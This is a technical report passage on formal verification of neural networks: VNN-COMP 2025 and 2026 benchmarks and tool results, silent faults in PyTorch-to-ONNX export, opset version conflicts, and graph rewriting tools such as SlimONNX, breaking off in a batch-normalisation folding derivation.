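In other benchmarks, verifiers could read the model but not the property. The first version of VNN-LIB allowed comparisons between individual values but no arithmetic on them. For the absolute-value network, the simple true property y ≥ x/2 requires such arithmetic. To check it, a user could add a connection that carries x past the hidden layers, compute g = y − x/2 in a final layer and use the verifier to prove g ≥ 0.

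LinearizeNN uses this method for a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway. The proposers had approximated the controller with linear models and wanted to prove that the error stays within limits:

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

The limits on the output depend on the input x, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer for each local model. The network already had an image generator in front of the controller, so its inputs are four numbers, two for the aircraft's state and two for the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. A proof therefore covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from what the camera records.

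The ml4acopf benchmark shows how a limit of the property language can create an operator problem. Its network predicts how to operate a power grid, using only Gemm and ReLU. The goal is to determine how badly the prediction can violate the grid's physical and technical limits, such as the balance of power at each node and the maximum flow on each line. The formulas for these limits contain squares, sines and cosines, but the property language, VNN-LIB, had no trigonometric functions. The benchmark therefore adds a second part to the network that calculates the violations. A tool with rules for Gemm and ReLU could have handled the predictor alone, but the added part also requires rules for sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric operations.

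α,β-CROWN solved 63 of the 69 instances and PyRAT 39. SobolBox came second with 57 because it only has to run the network. It reported that the property holds in 54 of those cases, and none of these answers is a proof.

An attached calculation leaves the original network intact within the larger graph, so a proof still applies to the original if the added part expresses the property correctly. Stacked paths also preserve the network's function. The replacements in ViT, YOLO and NN4Sys change the function, so a proof about them applies only to the benchmark.

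Several further benchmarks leave out or approximate part of the system:

- LSNC-ReLU concerns a controller for a small flying vehicle. The proposers trained a ReLU network to imitate the vehicle's motion, which removed the trigonometric functions. The proof depends on how well that network matches the vehicle.
- MetaRoom concerns tiny camera movements. The proposers calculated the lowest and highest value of each pixel in advance, so the verifier never sees the step that turns a camera position into an image. The permitted set then includes combinations of pixels that no camera position produces, and a counterexample may be one of them.
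- safeNLP classifies sentences, but the verified network receives 30 numbers that a language model has already computed from the text. It has one hidden layer of 128 units, and the language model lies outside the proof.

### Tracks and participation in 2025

Seven tools took part in the final 2025 evaluation: α,β-CROWN, SobolBox, nnenum, NeuralSAT from George Mason University, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, CORA from the Technical University of Munich and NNV from Vanderbilt University. The competition divided its benchmarks into two tracks, as it had first done in 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 8 teams and 20 benchmarks for that edition.

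The tool teams vote on which benchmarks the organisers should score. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one but fewer than half do. In 2025, 16 benchmarks entered the regular track and 9 entered the extended track, and every benchmark received at least one vote. The overall ranking depends on the regular track, where the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share.

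The table below shows how many regular-track instances each tool earned points on. A dash means the published results have no entry for the tool.

| Benchmark (instances) | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186 | 186 | 185 | 183 | 110 | 186 | 161 |
| cersyve (12) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 3 | – | 6 |
| cGAN (21) | 21 | 21 | 21 | – | 16 | 17 | 19 |
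| CIFAR100 (200) | 129 | 112 | 86 | 10 | 190 | – | – |
| Collins RUL CNN (62) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 34 |
| CORA (180) | 153 | 152 | 148 | 143 | 76 | 23 | – |
| Dist Shift (72) | 72 | 72 | 71 | 72 | 54 | – | – |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 41 | 60 | 60 |
| MalBeWare (150) | 150 | 146 | 139 | 97 | 53 | 137 | – |
| MetaRoom (100) | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 51 | – |
| NN4Sys (194) | 194 | 120 | 40 | – | 17 | 22 | 107 |
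| safeNLP (1,080) | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 | 982 | 348 | 976 | 1,010 |
| SAT ReLU (100) | 100 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 18 | 44 | 10 |
| SoundnessBench (50) | 50 | 42 | – | 18 | – | – | – |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 175 | 153 | 103 | 5 | 1 | – | – |
| TLL Verify Bench (32) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 17 | 18 | 32 |

Participation was much thinner in the extended track.

| Benchmark (instances) | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | SobolBox |
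|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTSDB YOLO (39) | 39 | – | 39 | – | – | – | – |
| Collins Aerospace (6) | 6 | – | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| LSNC-ReLU (80) | 80 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ml4acopf (69) | 63 | – | 39 | – | 17 | – | 57 |
| ReLUSplitter (220) | 171 | – | 77 | 6 | 4 | 24 | – |
| Traffic signs (45) | 43 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| VGGNet16 (18) | 18 | – | 14 | – | 1 | 15 | – |
| ViT (200) | 125 | 67 | 83 | – | – | – | – |
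| YOLO (72) | 61 | 52 | 40 | – | 71 | – | – |

Not all of these points reflect correct proofs. Every instance of SoundnessBench has a hidden counterexample, so all 18 of CORA's answers there and 12 of NeuralSAT's 42 were false claims that the property holds. The organisers penalised these claims only in a second count, which allowed a small numerical tolerance because the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware. In that count, they also marked 19 of NNV's 190 answers on CIFAR100 as wrong. One of the methods NNV uses for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may also explain its lead on YOLO.

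The 16 regular benchmarks and seven tools make 112 possible pairs, of which 96 (86%) have a result. In the extended track, 26 of 63 pairs (41%) have one. Part of this difference follows from the vote, since teams have good reason to choose benchmarks their tools can already run. The schedule also leaves little time to add new operators. According to the VNN-COMP website, the organisers announced the final tracks on 21 June 2025 and closed submissions on 14 July.

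Even the 86% figure overstates how well verifiers would handle models from outside the field, because the benchmark proposers had already adapted many of the networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed 7 of the 25 benchmarks, and its tool is the only one with a result on all of them.

### Why a tool has no result

The two tables contain 53 dashes, but missing operators explain only some of them. Runtime errors, time-outs and "unknown" answers all score zero points. Every tool in a benchmark's published results solved at least one instance, so a dash probably covers both tools that solved nothing and tools that were not entered. PyRAT's developers said they had entered all 25 benchmarks, but the results include the tool for only 22. CORA has results on seven benchmarks that its team did not list, and none on NN4Sys, which the team did list.

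Many of nnenum's 12 dashes are probably due to missing operator support. Its developers built it for ReLU networks, and it has no results on Dist Shift and YOLO, which contain sigmoids, or on ViT and ml4acopf. It also has none on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have residual connections. In 2026 the team reported adding "some support for residual connections", which suggests that the earlier version did not handle them adequately. Yet in 2025 nnenum solved all of LinearizeNN, which also carries values past some layers, so a label such as "residual" is too coarse to predict which networks a tool can handle.

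SobolBox, which needs no operator rules, accounts for 15 of the dashes. Its limit of 21,201 inputs would exclude VGGNet16, which has about 150,000 inputs, and the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which has 1.2 million. The limit cannot explain all its other dashes, because one is for CIFAR100, which has only 3,072 inputs.

Several other missing results cannot be due to unusual activation functions. LSNC-ReLU is a fully connected network with 275 parameters whose only non-linear function is ReLU, but only α,β-CROWN has a result on it. ReLUSplitter rewrites older fully connected and convolutional benchmarks to make them harder. NeuralSAT has no result on it, although one of its two developers co-proposed the benchmark and the tool handles such networks elsewhere. The simplest explanation is the NeuralSAT team's statement that it entered the regular track, although it also obtained results on ViT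 and YOLO.

SoundnessBench uses only operators that the main tools support, yet four tools have no result on it. Its proposers hid the counterexamples so that common search methods would miss them. A sound verifier that fails to find one can only answer "unknown", so a missing result may reflect correct behaviour. VGGNet16 uses only convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling but has 138 million parameters, so memory and time are more likely obstacles than unsupported operators. Licences and small teams' limited time for maintenance may also keep tools out.

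### The 2026 competition

Participation grew in 2026, when eleven teams submitted 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues give their final places and the benchmarks that each team declared.

| Place | Tool | Declared benchmarks (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 30 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 30 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 30 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 24 |
| 5 | NNV | 24 |
| 6 | CORA | 19 |
| 7 | Bright | 11 |
| 8 | n2v | 30 |
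| 9 | SuperSimple | 30 |
| 10 | ACT | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 12 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 11 |
| 13 | Agate | 17 |

Tools that entered more benchmarks did not always rank higher. Bright, which supports few operators, entered 11 benchmarks and finished ahead of two tools that entered all 30. Agate entered 17 and came last, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 extended track moved into it, including ViT, YOLO, ml4acopf and the traffic-sign networks on which only one tool had scored the year before. Four of the six benchmarks now in the extended track are new, and their properties are written only in VNN-LIB 2.0, so they test support for the new property language as well as for operators. PyRAT's developers extended their tool to handle properties with several inputs and networks, and CORA's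 team declared two of the four new benchmarks.

Broad operator support appears to take less work than it used to, judging by two of the tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier by one researcher at RWTH Aachen University, first searches for counterexamples and then makes one proof attempt without splitting. It could enter every benchmark because it takes its bounding rules from auto_LiRPA. However, an error in a shared rule could affect every tool that relies on the library.

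Two developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from Anthropic, and it finished second. This is strong evidence that a small team can now write rules for many operators quickly. It is weaker evidence that all the rules are sound, because the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark has a known answer.

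The simplified models remained in use. The 2026 vision transformers still use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, the YOLO network still has the small backbone, and the learned index is still one network instead of a tree. More tools can now attempt these benchmarks, but an engineer with one of the original designs would still have to check whether any verifier accepts it.

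## What goes wrong when a model is exported to ONNX, 2022–2026

The competition supplies its networks as ONNX files, but an engineer with a new model must first create one with an exporter. The exporter can stop with an error, which the engineer will notice, but it can also write a valid file that computes a different function from the original model.

### From program code to a graph

A PyTorch model is a Python program, and it may contain branches, loops and data structures that an ordinary ONNX graph does not have. The exporter therefore first works out which tensor operations the program applies to example inputs supplied by the engineer. It writes any non-tensor argument into the file as a fixed value. For example, if the program takes an image tensor and a numerical threshold, and the engineer exports it with a threshold of 0.5, a proof about the file applies only to that threshold.

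The exporter then maps each captured operation to ONNX operators, often without a one-to-one match. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of torch.max, which returns both the largest value in each row and its position. ONNX needs two operators for this, ReduceMax and ArgMax.

The available operators depend on the opset, so the exporter also needs a target opset version. PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025), the exporter's reference page, recommends choosing an opset that the user's runtime or compiler supports. The verifier has to support it too.

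Constant folding shortens the graph. The exporter calculates every part that does not depend on the input and stores only the result.

The exporter fixes the size of each dimension to that of the example inputs, unless the engineer marks it as free. Suppose a model flattens images of 28 by 28 pixels into lists of 784 numbers. With a batch size of 1, the exporter can store the new shape, (1, 784), as a constant. With a free batch size, the graph may need extra nodes that read the size at run time and build the shape from it. If an engineer exports a fixed version for the verifier and a free one for the product, the engineer verifies a different file from the one the company deploys.

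### One linear layer, several graphs

A linear layer with weights W and bias b computes

y = xWᵀ + b.

A linear layer with 10 inputs and 5 outputs has a 5 × 10 weight matrix W. For a batch of 32 examples, the input x is a 32 × 10 matrix, and one Gemm node can transpose W, multiply x by it and add the bias. A transformer applies the same layer at every position of a sequence, so with seven positions x has the shape 32 × 7 × 10. Gemm cannot take this input because it works only on two-dimensional matrices. MatMul can, but it does not transpose W or add the bias.

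| Input shape | Possible nodes | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 10 | Gemm | W, b |
| 32 × 7 × 10 | Transpose, MatMul, Add | W, b |
| 32 × 7 × 10 | MatMul, Add | Wᵀ, b |
| 32 × 7 × 10 | Reshape, Gemm, Reshape | W, b, two shapes |

The third row shows the second row's graph after constant folding. W does not depend on the input, so the exporter can transpose it in advance. The graph in the last row merges the first two dimensions into one of size 224, applies the layer, and then separates them again. In exact arithmetic, all the graphs apply the same layer to each list of 10 numbers, but a verifier may accept only some of them, as with the two graphs of the absolute-value network.

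PyTorch's reference page does not guarantee any of these forms, so an engineer has to inspect the exported file to see which one it contains. DNNV merges a MatMul and an Add into one Gemm, which is possible only when the input has two dimensions.

### PyTorch's change of exporter

PyTorch has replaced the method its ONNX exporter uses to capture a model's computation. The older exporter, described in PyTorch's *TorchScript-based ONNX Exporter*, runs the model once and records the operations it performs, so it can miss branches that other inputs would take. Suppose a model computes the absolute value with the rule "if x is positive, return x, otherwise return −x". Exporting it with x = 3 as the example records only the first branch, so the exported file returns every input unchanged. The export can finish without an error, even though the file returns −2 for x = −2 when it should return 2.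 A verifier could then prove that the file's output never exceeds its input, which is false of the original model.

The newer exporter uses a different capture program, torch.export, which removes Python's control flow, with certain exceptions. It also records the conditions that tensor shapes must meet for the graph to remain valid for other inputs. For models with loops, PyTorch refers users to torch.cond, a function that expresses control flow explicitly and so keeps the branch in the graph.

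The transition took several releases. PyTorch introduced the newer exporter as a separate function and later joined it to the standard one.

| PyTorch version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | The newer exporter becomes available as a separate function |
| 2.5 | The standard export function can use either exporter |
| 2.6 | Constant folding is always on |
| 2.7 | Further optimisation of the graph is on by default |
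| 2.9 | The newer exporter becomes the default |

An engineer who reruns an old export script after upgrading to version 2.9 may therefore get a different graph from the same weights. Any earlier verification result applies only to the earlier file.

Several default settings also matter for verification. The exporter stores the weights in a separate file, so a tool that reads only the main file gets a graph without weights. Users now have to take the model out of training mode themselves, or the export may include training-only steps such as dropout, which randomly sets values to zero. Two options are off by default. One checks the exported model with ONNX Runtime, and the other falls back to the TorchScript exporter, and its older method of capture, if the newer exporter fails.

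### A survey and 200 repaired faults

Jajal and colleagues presented their study at ISSTA, a software-testing conference, in 2024. It covers the converters to ONNX from two training frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

The study began with a survey of users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Of the 2,213 people contacted, 92 gave valid answers, and 39 of these used ONNX. Among the 54 respondents who used some conversion tool, 32 reported problems with ONNX. Of those 32, 19 reported crashes and 19 reported differences in performance between the original and converted models. Only 14 respondents deployed models on embedded devices, while 59 built web applications, so the answers may not be typical of companies that make safety-critical equipment.

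The researchers then studied faults users had reported on GitHub. They kept closed issues that contained enough information, such as a link to a fix, and drew 100 at random for each converter. The table combines the results for both converters.

| Cause | Crash | Wrong model | Other or unreported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | 47 | 7 | 3 | 57 |
| Type problem | 22 | 30 | 2 | 54 |
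| Algorithmic error | 7 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tensor shape | 9 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Other | 16 | 3 | 13 | 32 |
| Total | 112 | 65 | 23 | 200 |

A "wrong model" is a valid file that behaves incorrectly. An "incompatibility" is a mismatch between programming interfaces, inside the converter or with another library. "Type problem" covers both wrong number types and faults in handling particular operators.

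Incompatibilities caused a crash in 47 of 57 cases, so engineers usually notice them. Type problems produced a wrong model more often than a crash. They are more dangerous for verification because the resulting file loads normally.

Of the 200 faults, 148 occurred while the converter was mapping operations to ONNX operators. Another 19 occurred during graph optimisation, 14 of them in the TensorFlow converter, including one involving incorrect constant folding. Jajal and colleagues suggest that the TensorFlow converter may have more optimisation faults because the ONNX team maintains it, whereas PyTorch's own engineers maintain the PyTorch converter and may better understand how an optimisation affects a model.

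Wrong models make up 33% of the repaired issues, but this figure doesn't measure how often exports go wrong. Users report a wrong model only if they notice it, so the share among all faults could be higher. The data predate PyTorch 2.1, so the PyTorch figures describe the TorchScript exporter. The newer exporter uses different code to capture and translate models, and its error rates may be higher or lower.

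The effect of a silent error on a proof depends on what the company deploys. If the product runs the exported file, the proof still applies because the verifier checked a network with the same error, although that network may perform worse than the one the developers tested. If the product runs the model directly in PyTorch, the proof is about a different network. Of the 32 survey respondents who described how they decide on deployment, 13 deployed directly from the training framework.

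### Tests on real and generated models

Bug reports do not show how often a conversion succeeds, so Jajal and colleagues also ran the converters. They took 1,761 real models that Hugging Face offered for both PyTorch and TensorFlow. To test less familiar structures, they generated 3,544 models of 15 to 100 nodes each with NNSmith, a program that assembles random but valid networks. They converted every model, loaded the result into ONNX Runtime and compared its outputs with those of the original.

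| Outcome | TensorFlow, real | TensorFlow, generated | PyTorch, real | PyTorch, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own conversion software failed | 456 | – | 342 | – |
| The converter failed | 65 | 800 | 20 | 2 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 19 | 757 | 27 | 741 |
| The outputs differed | 9 | 220 | 11 | 100 |
| The outputs matched | 1,212 | 43 | 1,361 | 881 |
| Total | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,761 | 1,724 |

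The text of the paper counts 1,605 real models, or 5,149 with the generated ones, while its results start from 1,761 in each framework.

Conversion rarely changed how real models behaved. Of the 2,593 converted models that ran, 20 (0.8%) gave different outputs from the originals. Outright failures were more common. The paper reports that crashes and incorrect behaviour affected about 5% of real models, but this excludes 798 failures in Hugging Face's software, which prepares a model before passing it to the converter. With those included, 27% of the 3,522 attempts failed to produce a working file with matching outputs.

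Generated models did much worse. The paper gives a mismatch rate of 9%, but this is a share of all 3,544 models, most of which never ran. Of the 1,244 that ran, 320 (26%) gave different outputs. The rate was 84% for TensorFlow and 10% for PyTorch. The 802 failed conversions of generated models came from only four places in the code, so the failures were not all independent.

An output counted as different if any element deviated by 10⁻⁷ or more, a much stricter limit than NNSmith's own 10⁻³. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so an output of that size fails even if only its last binary digit differs. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from ordinary rounding rather than a wrong graph.

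The models with mismatches used the same operators as the correct ones, apart from one or two, so single operators did not explain the mismatches. Jajal and colleagues therefore compared sequences of operators along the paths through each graph. In 312 of the 320 mismatching models, they found at least one sequence that also occurred in another mismatching model but never in a correct one. After reduction, the sequences were three to five operators long. Very few of them appeared in the converter developers' test models, so it is plausible that the developers had not noticed these faults.

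This evidence about the cause is only suggestive. The TensorFlow comparison group had just 43 correct models, so a harmless sequence could easily be missing from it. The PyTorch comparison, with 881 correct models, is more convincing, but only one of its 131 suspicious sequences occurred in more than three models. The researchers did not test the sequences in isolation to see whether they produce the error.

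Conversion can fail unpredictably even for a familiar architecture. Of the 65 real models on which the TensorFlow converter failed, 56 were versions of T5, a language model. The converter handled another 183 versions of T5 correctly, and the researchers could not find out why it failed on the 56.

The results suggest that a standard architecture will probably keep its behaviour once it converts to ONNX. An engineer who wants a proof about a custom design needs to compare the converted model with the original more carefully, even if the design contains only common operators.

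### Whether new ONNX versions cause the faults

Users often blame version changes for failed conversions, and three of the 16 survey respondents who described their remedies said they try another version. Jajal and colleagues tested this explanation. The first 18 opsets added 149 operators and made 217 updates. If these changes caused faults, more issues should follow large releases than small ones.

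The researchers assigned each issue in their sample to the latest ONNX release before it. The rank correlation between the size of a release and the number of issues that followed was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfectly increasing relation. For incompatibilities and type problems alone, it was 0.33. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that changes in the operator sets are associated with more faults.

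The data support only a weaker conclusion, that there is no clear sign that large releases produce bursts of faults. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers merged opsets 2 to 7 and dropped the first and last releases, which leaves about eleven data points. With so few, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one. Assigning issues to opsets by date is also imprecise, because converters adopt new opsets with a delay and an issue may concern an older one.

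The result also doesn't show how version changes affect verifiers. Users can choose which opset a converter targets, and large teams continuously update the main converters. A verifier has to read whatever opset the file declares, often with code that a small research group last updated for a competition. Version changes could therefore often cause verifiers to reject files, even if they cause few converter faults.

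### When a reader and a file disagree about the opset

A higher opset number often doesn't change the definitions of the operators a model uses. Each operator's version is the number of the opset that last changed it. The absolute-value network with Gemm and Relu is marked as opset 25, but Gemm has kept the same definition since opset 13 and Relu since opset 14. A verifier that rejects the file because of its opset number may already have correct rules for every node in it.

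Many changes to an operator's definition are harmless too. The ONNX versioning rules require a new version even if the operator only gains an optional setting whose default preserves the old behaviour, or accepts another number type. For example, opset 14 extended Relu to integers, which makes no difference to a network that uses only 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Softmax is an exception, because opset 13 changed what it computes. ONNX's official definition, *Softmax*, describes both versions. Up to opset 12, the operator flattens its input into a two-dimensional matrix, splitting the dimensions at a position called the axis (1 by default), and makes each row sum to 1. From opset 13 on, it works along one dimension, by default the last. The developer daquexian (2020) proposed the change so that ONNX would match TensorFlow and PyTorch.

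When a Softmax node does not specify an axis, ONNX's older and newer definitions can give different outputs. For an input of shape (2, 3, 4) in which all the values are equal, the older definition treats the input as two rows of 12 values, so every output is 1/12. The newer one treats it as six groups of four, so every output is 1/4. The two definitions agree if the axis is the last dimension, as it is by default for the two-dimensional output of an ordinary classifier. A verifier that implements only one definition can therefore pass many tests and still be wrong about a model with three-dimensional data.

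This mistake has occurred in production software. A bug report for TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, shows that version 0.23.0 applied the newer definition to files of every opset. In a test with a random input of shape (2, 3, 4), its output differed from ONNX Runtime's by up to about 0.47, with no error message. TVM lacked the older definition, so a tool can support the latest opset and still misread older files.

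ONNX Runtime had a similar fault in the part that runs models through WebNN, a programming interface for web browsers. ONNX Runtime's *[WebNN] Correct behavior of Softmax < opset 13*, a code change, fixed it by reshaping the input to two dimensions, applying Softmax and restoring the original shape.

Changing where a node stores its settings can also cause silent errors. Since opset 13, Squeeze, like Unsqueeze, has taken the dimensions it acts on as a separate input instead of an attribute. OmarAzizi, in *[Fix][Relax][ONNX] Preserve ONNX Squeeze axes attribute for opset < 13*, reports that TVM checked only for the separate input. In files from earlier opsets, it found none and removed every dimension of size 1. Removing only the first dimension of a tensor of shape (1, 3, 1) should give (3, 1), but TVM produced (3).

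Tools that read ONNX files can avoid such errors by handling each version of an operator separately. The Qualcomm list, for example, includes versions 1, 11 and 13 of Softmax, which cover both definitions of the operator.

### What the version converter can do

ONNX provides a version converter so that a model written for one opset can run on software that supports another. It converts the model one opset at a time, using small programs called adapters to change each operator whose definition differs between the two opsets. The standard converter handles only official ONNX operators, so custom operators need their own adapters.

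Most upgrades require little work. A copy of the ONNX source code indexed in December 2025 lists adapters for 79 operators for the step from opset 12 to 13. The node stays the same for 73 of these operators and needs to change for the other six, which include Softmax and Squeeze.

One of the 73, Hardmax, is doubtful. It marks the largest value with 1 and the rest with 0. Its definition changed along with Softmax's, but the converter leaves the operator unchanged. For a three-dimensional input with no specified axis, the upgrade would apparently change which values Hardmax compares. Networks rarely contain Hardmax, but the case shows that an engineer should compare a model's outputs before and after conversion.

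Some upgrades fail with an error. In one ONNX test run on 184 models, 4 failed and the test skipped 25. One of the failures was a version of the image classifier VGG with batch normalisation. It used a batch normalisation setting that newer versions of the operator no longer offer, so the converter was right to stop. Comments in the source code also list missing adapters, including those for the recurrent layers LSTM and GRU between opsets 6 and 7.

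A verifier that supports only older opsets needs newer models converted down, and ONNX's support for downgrades is much less complete than for upgrades. The ONNX rules call for an upgrade adapter with every breaking change but make the downgrade adapter optional. For the step from opset 13 back to 12, the source code has adapters for only five operators: Constant, ReduceSum, Squeeze, Unsqueeze and Split. An ONNX issue from the time of version 1.14.1 noted that downgrades, unlike upgrades, had no automatic test. The developers have since closed the issue as completed.

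If a required adapter is missing, the conversion stops with an error, as documented in *BaseConverter.h* for a library derived from the ONNX converter. The converter could take the absolute-value network from opset 25 down to 14, but it would fail there because it has no adapter that takes Relu back to 13. The two definitions of Relu do not differ for this network, so only the missing adapter prevents the conversion.

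NVIDIA's *ONNX Opset Guide* recommends exporting to the latest opset that the exporter supports and mentions the version converter as an option if the target software supports only older ones. Because the converter's support for downgrading has gaps, an engineer with access to the original model will often do better to export it again for an older opset. Microsoft's *convert_version* documents an alternative converter, which can call the ONNX one for versions it does not support itself.

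Engineers can also edit the opset number in the file by hand. Changing 14 to 13 would be safe for the absolute-value network. But if a file has a Softmax node that relies on the default axis, changing 13 to 12 would make the node flatten three-dimensional data, and the file would still load.

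## Rewriting exported graphs so that verifiers can read them, 2024–2026

An exported ONNX file can compute the right function and still contain structures that a verifier cannot read. In 2021, DNNV replaced some of these structures before calling a verifier, and newer programs specialise in such rewriting. Chip compilers also have trouble with exported graphs. Renesas, a Japanese semiconductor company, warns users of its DRP-AI accelerator that conversion to ONNX may replace some layers with structures the accelerator cannot process. It suggests trying ONNX Simplifier, a free program that rewrites the graph.

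In Renesas's example, a TensorFlow model passes through an exporter and then through ONNX Simplifier, which sets the input to one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With the input size fixed, most calculations on sizes have constant results, so constant folding removes those calculations. This helps a verifier as much as it helps a chip compiler. But the simplifier is one more program that may change the network's function before the verifier analyses it.

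### What runtimes and verifiers need from a graph

Inference optimisers such as ONNX Simplifier are designed to make models smaller and faster. Many of their rewrites also help verifiers, because they remove nodes that have no effect, such as one that adds zero or a Reshape that leaves the shape unchanged.

Merging several operators into a larger one can help hardware but make a graph unreadable to some verifiers. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes a step that replaces layer normalisation written out in elementary operators with a single LayerNormalization operator, which hardware can run with specialised code. A verifier with rules for squares, square roots and division but none for LayerNormalization could read the graph only before this step. A verifier with a dedicated LayerNormalization rule would benefit from the step, because it could use the fact that normalised values stay within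 fixed limits.

Zhongkui Ma, a verification researcher, wrote three open-source programs that prepare ONNX models for verifiers. He published accounts of the first two in January 2026.

| Program | What it produces from an ONNX file |
|---|---|
| ShapeONNX | The size of every tensor |
| SlimONNX | A simpler ONNX file |
| TorchONNX | A PyTorch program and a file of weights |

Ma argues in *SlimONNX* that inference optimisers are designed for speed and low memory use, while verifiers need visible layers, few nodes and the same graph every time. He gives the example of TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software, which can combine a convolution, normalisation, ReLU and pooling into one GPU routine. A verifier could not bound the individual steps of such a routine.

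Ma also claims that fewer nodes give tighter bounds, which is true only in some cases. Suppose one layer computes u = x and v = x, with x in [−1, 1], and the next computes y = u − v. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for y. Merging the two layers gives a single weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound becomes exact. However, a verifier that carries linear formulas through the network, as the leading ones do, finds y = 0 without merging. Folding batch normalisation into a convolution does not tighten even plain interval bounds, because multiplying an interval by a constant and shifting it is already exact. Ma reports no measurements of verification time or the number of properties solved before and after rewriting, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

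### Finding the size of every tensor

Verifiers need fixed tensor sizes, but a runtime can determine them once it receives an input. GitCode's *GE InferShape Feature Analysis*, the documentation of a graph compiler, describes how a runtime recalculates the shapes from each actual input and then allocates memory.

Exported vision transformers often contain short chains of nodes that compute a shape. Ma's *ShapeONNX* follows such a chain for an image tensor of shape (1, 3, 224, 224), which the network divides into 16-by-16-pixel patches.

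| Operator | Values in the result | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1, 3, 224, 224 | (4) |
| Gather, positions 2 and 3 | 224, 224 | (2) |
| Div by 16 | 14, 14 | (2) |
| Mul | 196 | a single number |
| Concat | 1, 196, −1 | (3) |
| Reshape | image data | (1, 196, 768) |

Reshape calculates the dimension marked −1 from the others. The image has 3 · 224 · 224 = 150,528 numbers, so this dimension is 150,528 / 196 = 768. A program that records only the right-hand column stores the fact that the target shape has three numbers but not their values, so it cannot determine the size of the final tensor. ShapeONNX records the shape of each tensor and, separately, the values of tensors that hold shapes.

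Ma's description of the missing values as a gap in ONNX is accurate only for the default settings. Since release 1.10, ONNX has had an option, off by default, to propagate shape values for a limited set of operators. The ONNX source code includes a warning that its shape inference may be incomplete. Another library, *onnx-shape-inference* on PyPI, follows the same chains and can keep an unknown size as a symbol, which ShapeONNX does not do.

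According to Ma, ShapeONNX processed 136 models from the 2024 competition in 9.5 seconds. It assumes a fixed input size and does not support the If or Loop operators, or unequal padding on opposite sides of an image. Ma calls the models "verified with static shapes", meaning that the program found their tensor sizes. He reports no proofs of the models' properties.

### Settings for each benchmark

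SlimONNX first converts the model to opset 20, so any error in that conversion would already be in the graph when simplification begins. It then infers the shapes, stores constants as initialisers, removes redundant nodes, merges layers and sorts the remaining nodes. It merges a MatMul and an Add into a Gemm, and most of the other merges involve batch normalisation.

Each rewrite in SlimONNX has its own switch, and the switches for merging are off by default. SlimONNX includes 23 presets for the competition's benchmarks. The one for ACAS Xu merges consecutive Gemm layers and records that the networks have no batch dimension. The one for vision transformers handles a Gemm whose output passes through a Reshape before batch normalisation. If the Gemm produces eight values and the Reshape arranges them as two channels of 2 by 2, the first four rows of the weight matrix need the first channel's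 normalisation constants, and the last four rows need the second channel's.

An engineer with a new model has no preset and must decide which rewrites are safe for it.

### Folding batch normalisation into the convolution before it

A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. With kernel W and bias b, its output is

y = W ∗ x + b,

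where ∗ stands for the sliding sum. After training, batch normalisation applies fixed constants to each channel:

z = γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

The mean μ and variance σ² come from the training data, γ and β are learned, and ε prevents division by zero. Collecting the constants gives a simpler form:

z = sy + t, with s = γ/√(σ² + ε) and t = β − sμ.

Substituting the convolution for y gives

z = s(W ∗ x + b) + t = (sW) ∗ x + (sb + t).

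This is a convolution with kernel sW and bias sb + t, the same form as in DNNV's simplification. Each output channel has its own s and t, which change only that channel's weights and bias.

Folding a normalisation into the convolution before it also works when the convolution pads its input. Many convolutions add zeros around the input so that the output has the same size. Take the input [1, 1], the kernel [1, 1, 1], no bias and one zero of padding on each side. The padded input is [0, 1, 1, 0], and the convolution returns [2, 2]. The normalisation 2y + 1 turns this into [5, 5]. The folded layer has kernel [2, 2, 2] and bias 1, and it also returns [5, 5], because both versions pad the same input with the same zeros.

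The derivation requires the mean and variance to be constant. In training mode, batch normalisation computes them from the current batch, so no fixed s and t exist. Qualcomm's chip software likewise accepts batch normalisation only outside training mode and with constants for all inputs except the data.

### Why the reverse order fails with padding

Some networks normalise first and convolve afterwards. Without padding, the algebra works in this order too:

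W ∗ (sx + t) + b = (sW) ∗ x + (b + t · ΣW),

where ΣW is the sum of the kernel weights. With several input channels, each has its own s and t, and the last term adds up their contributions.

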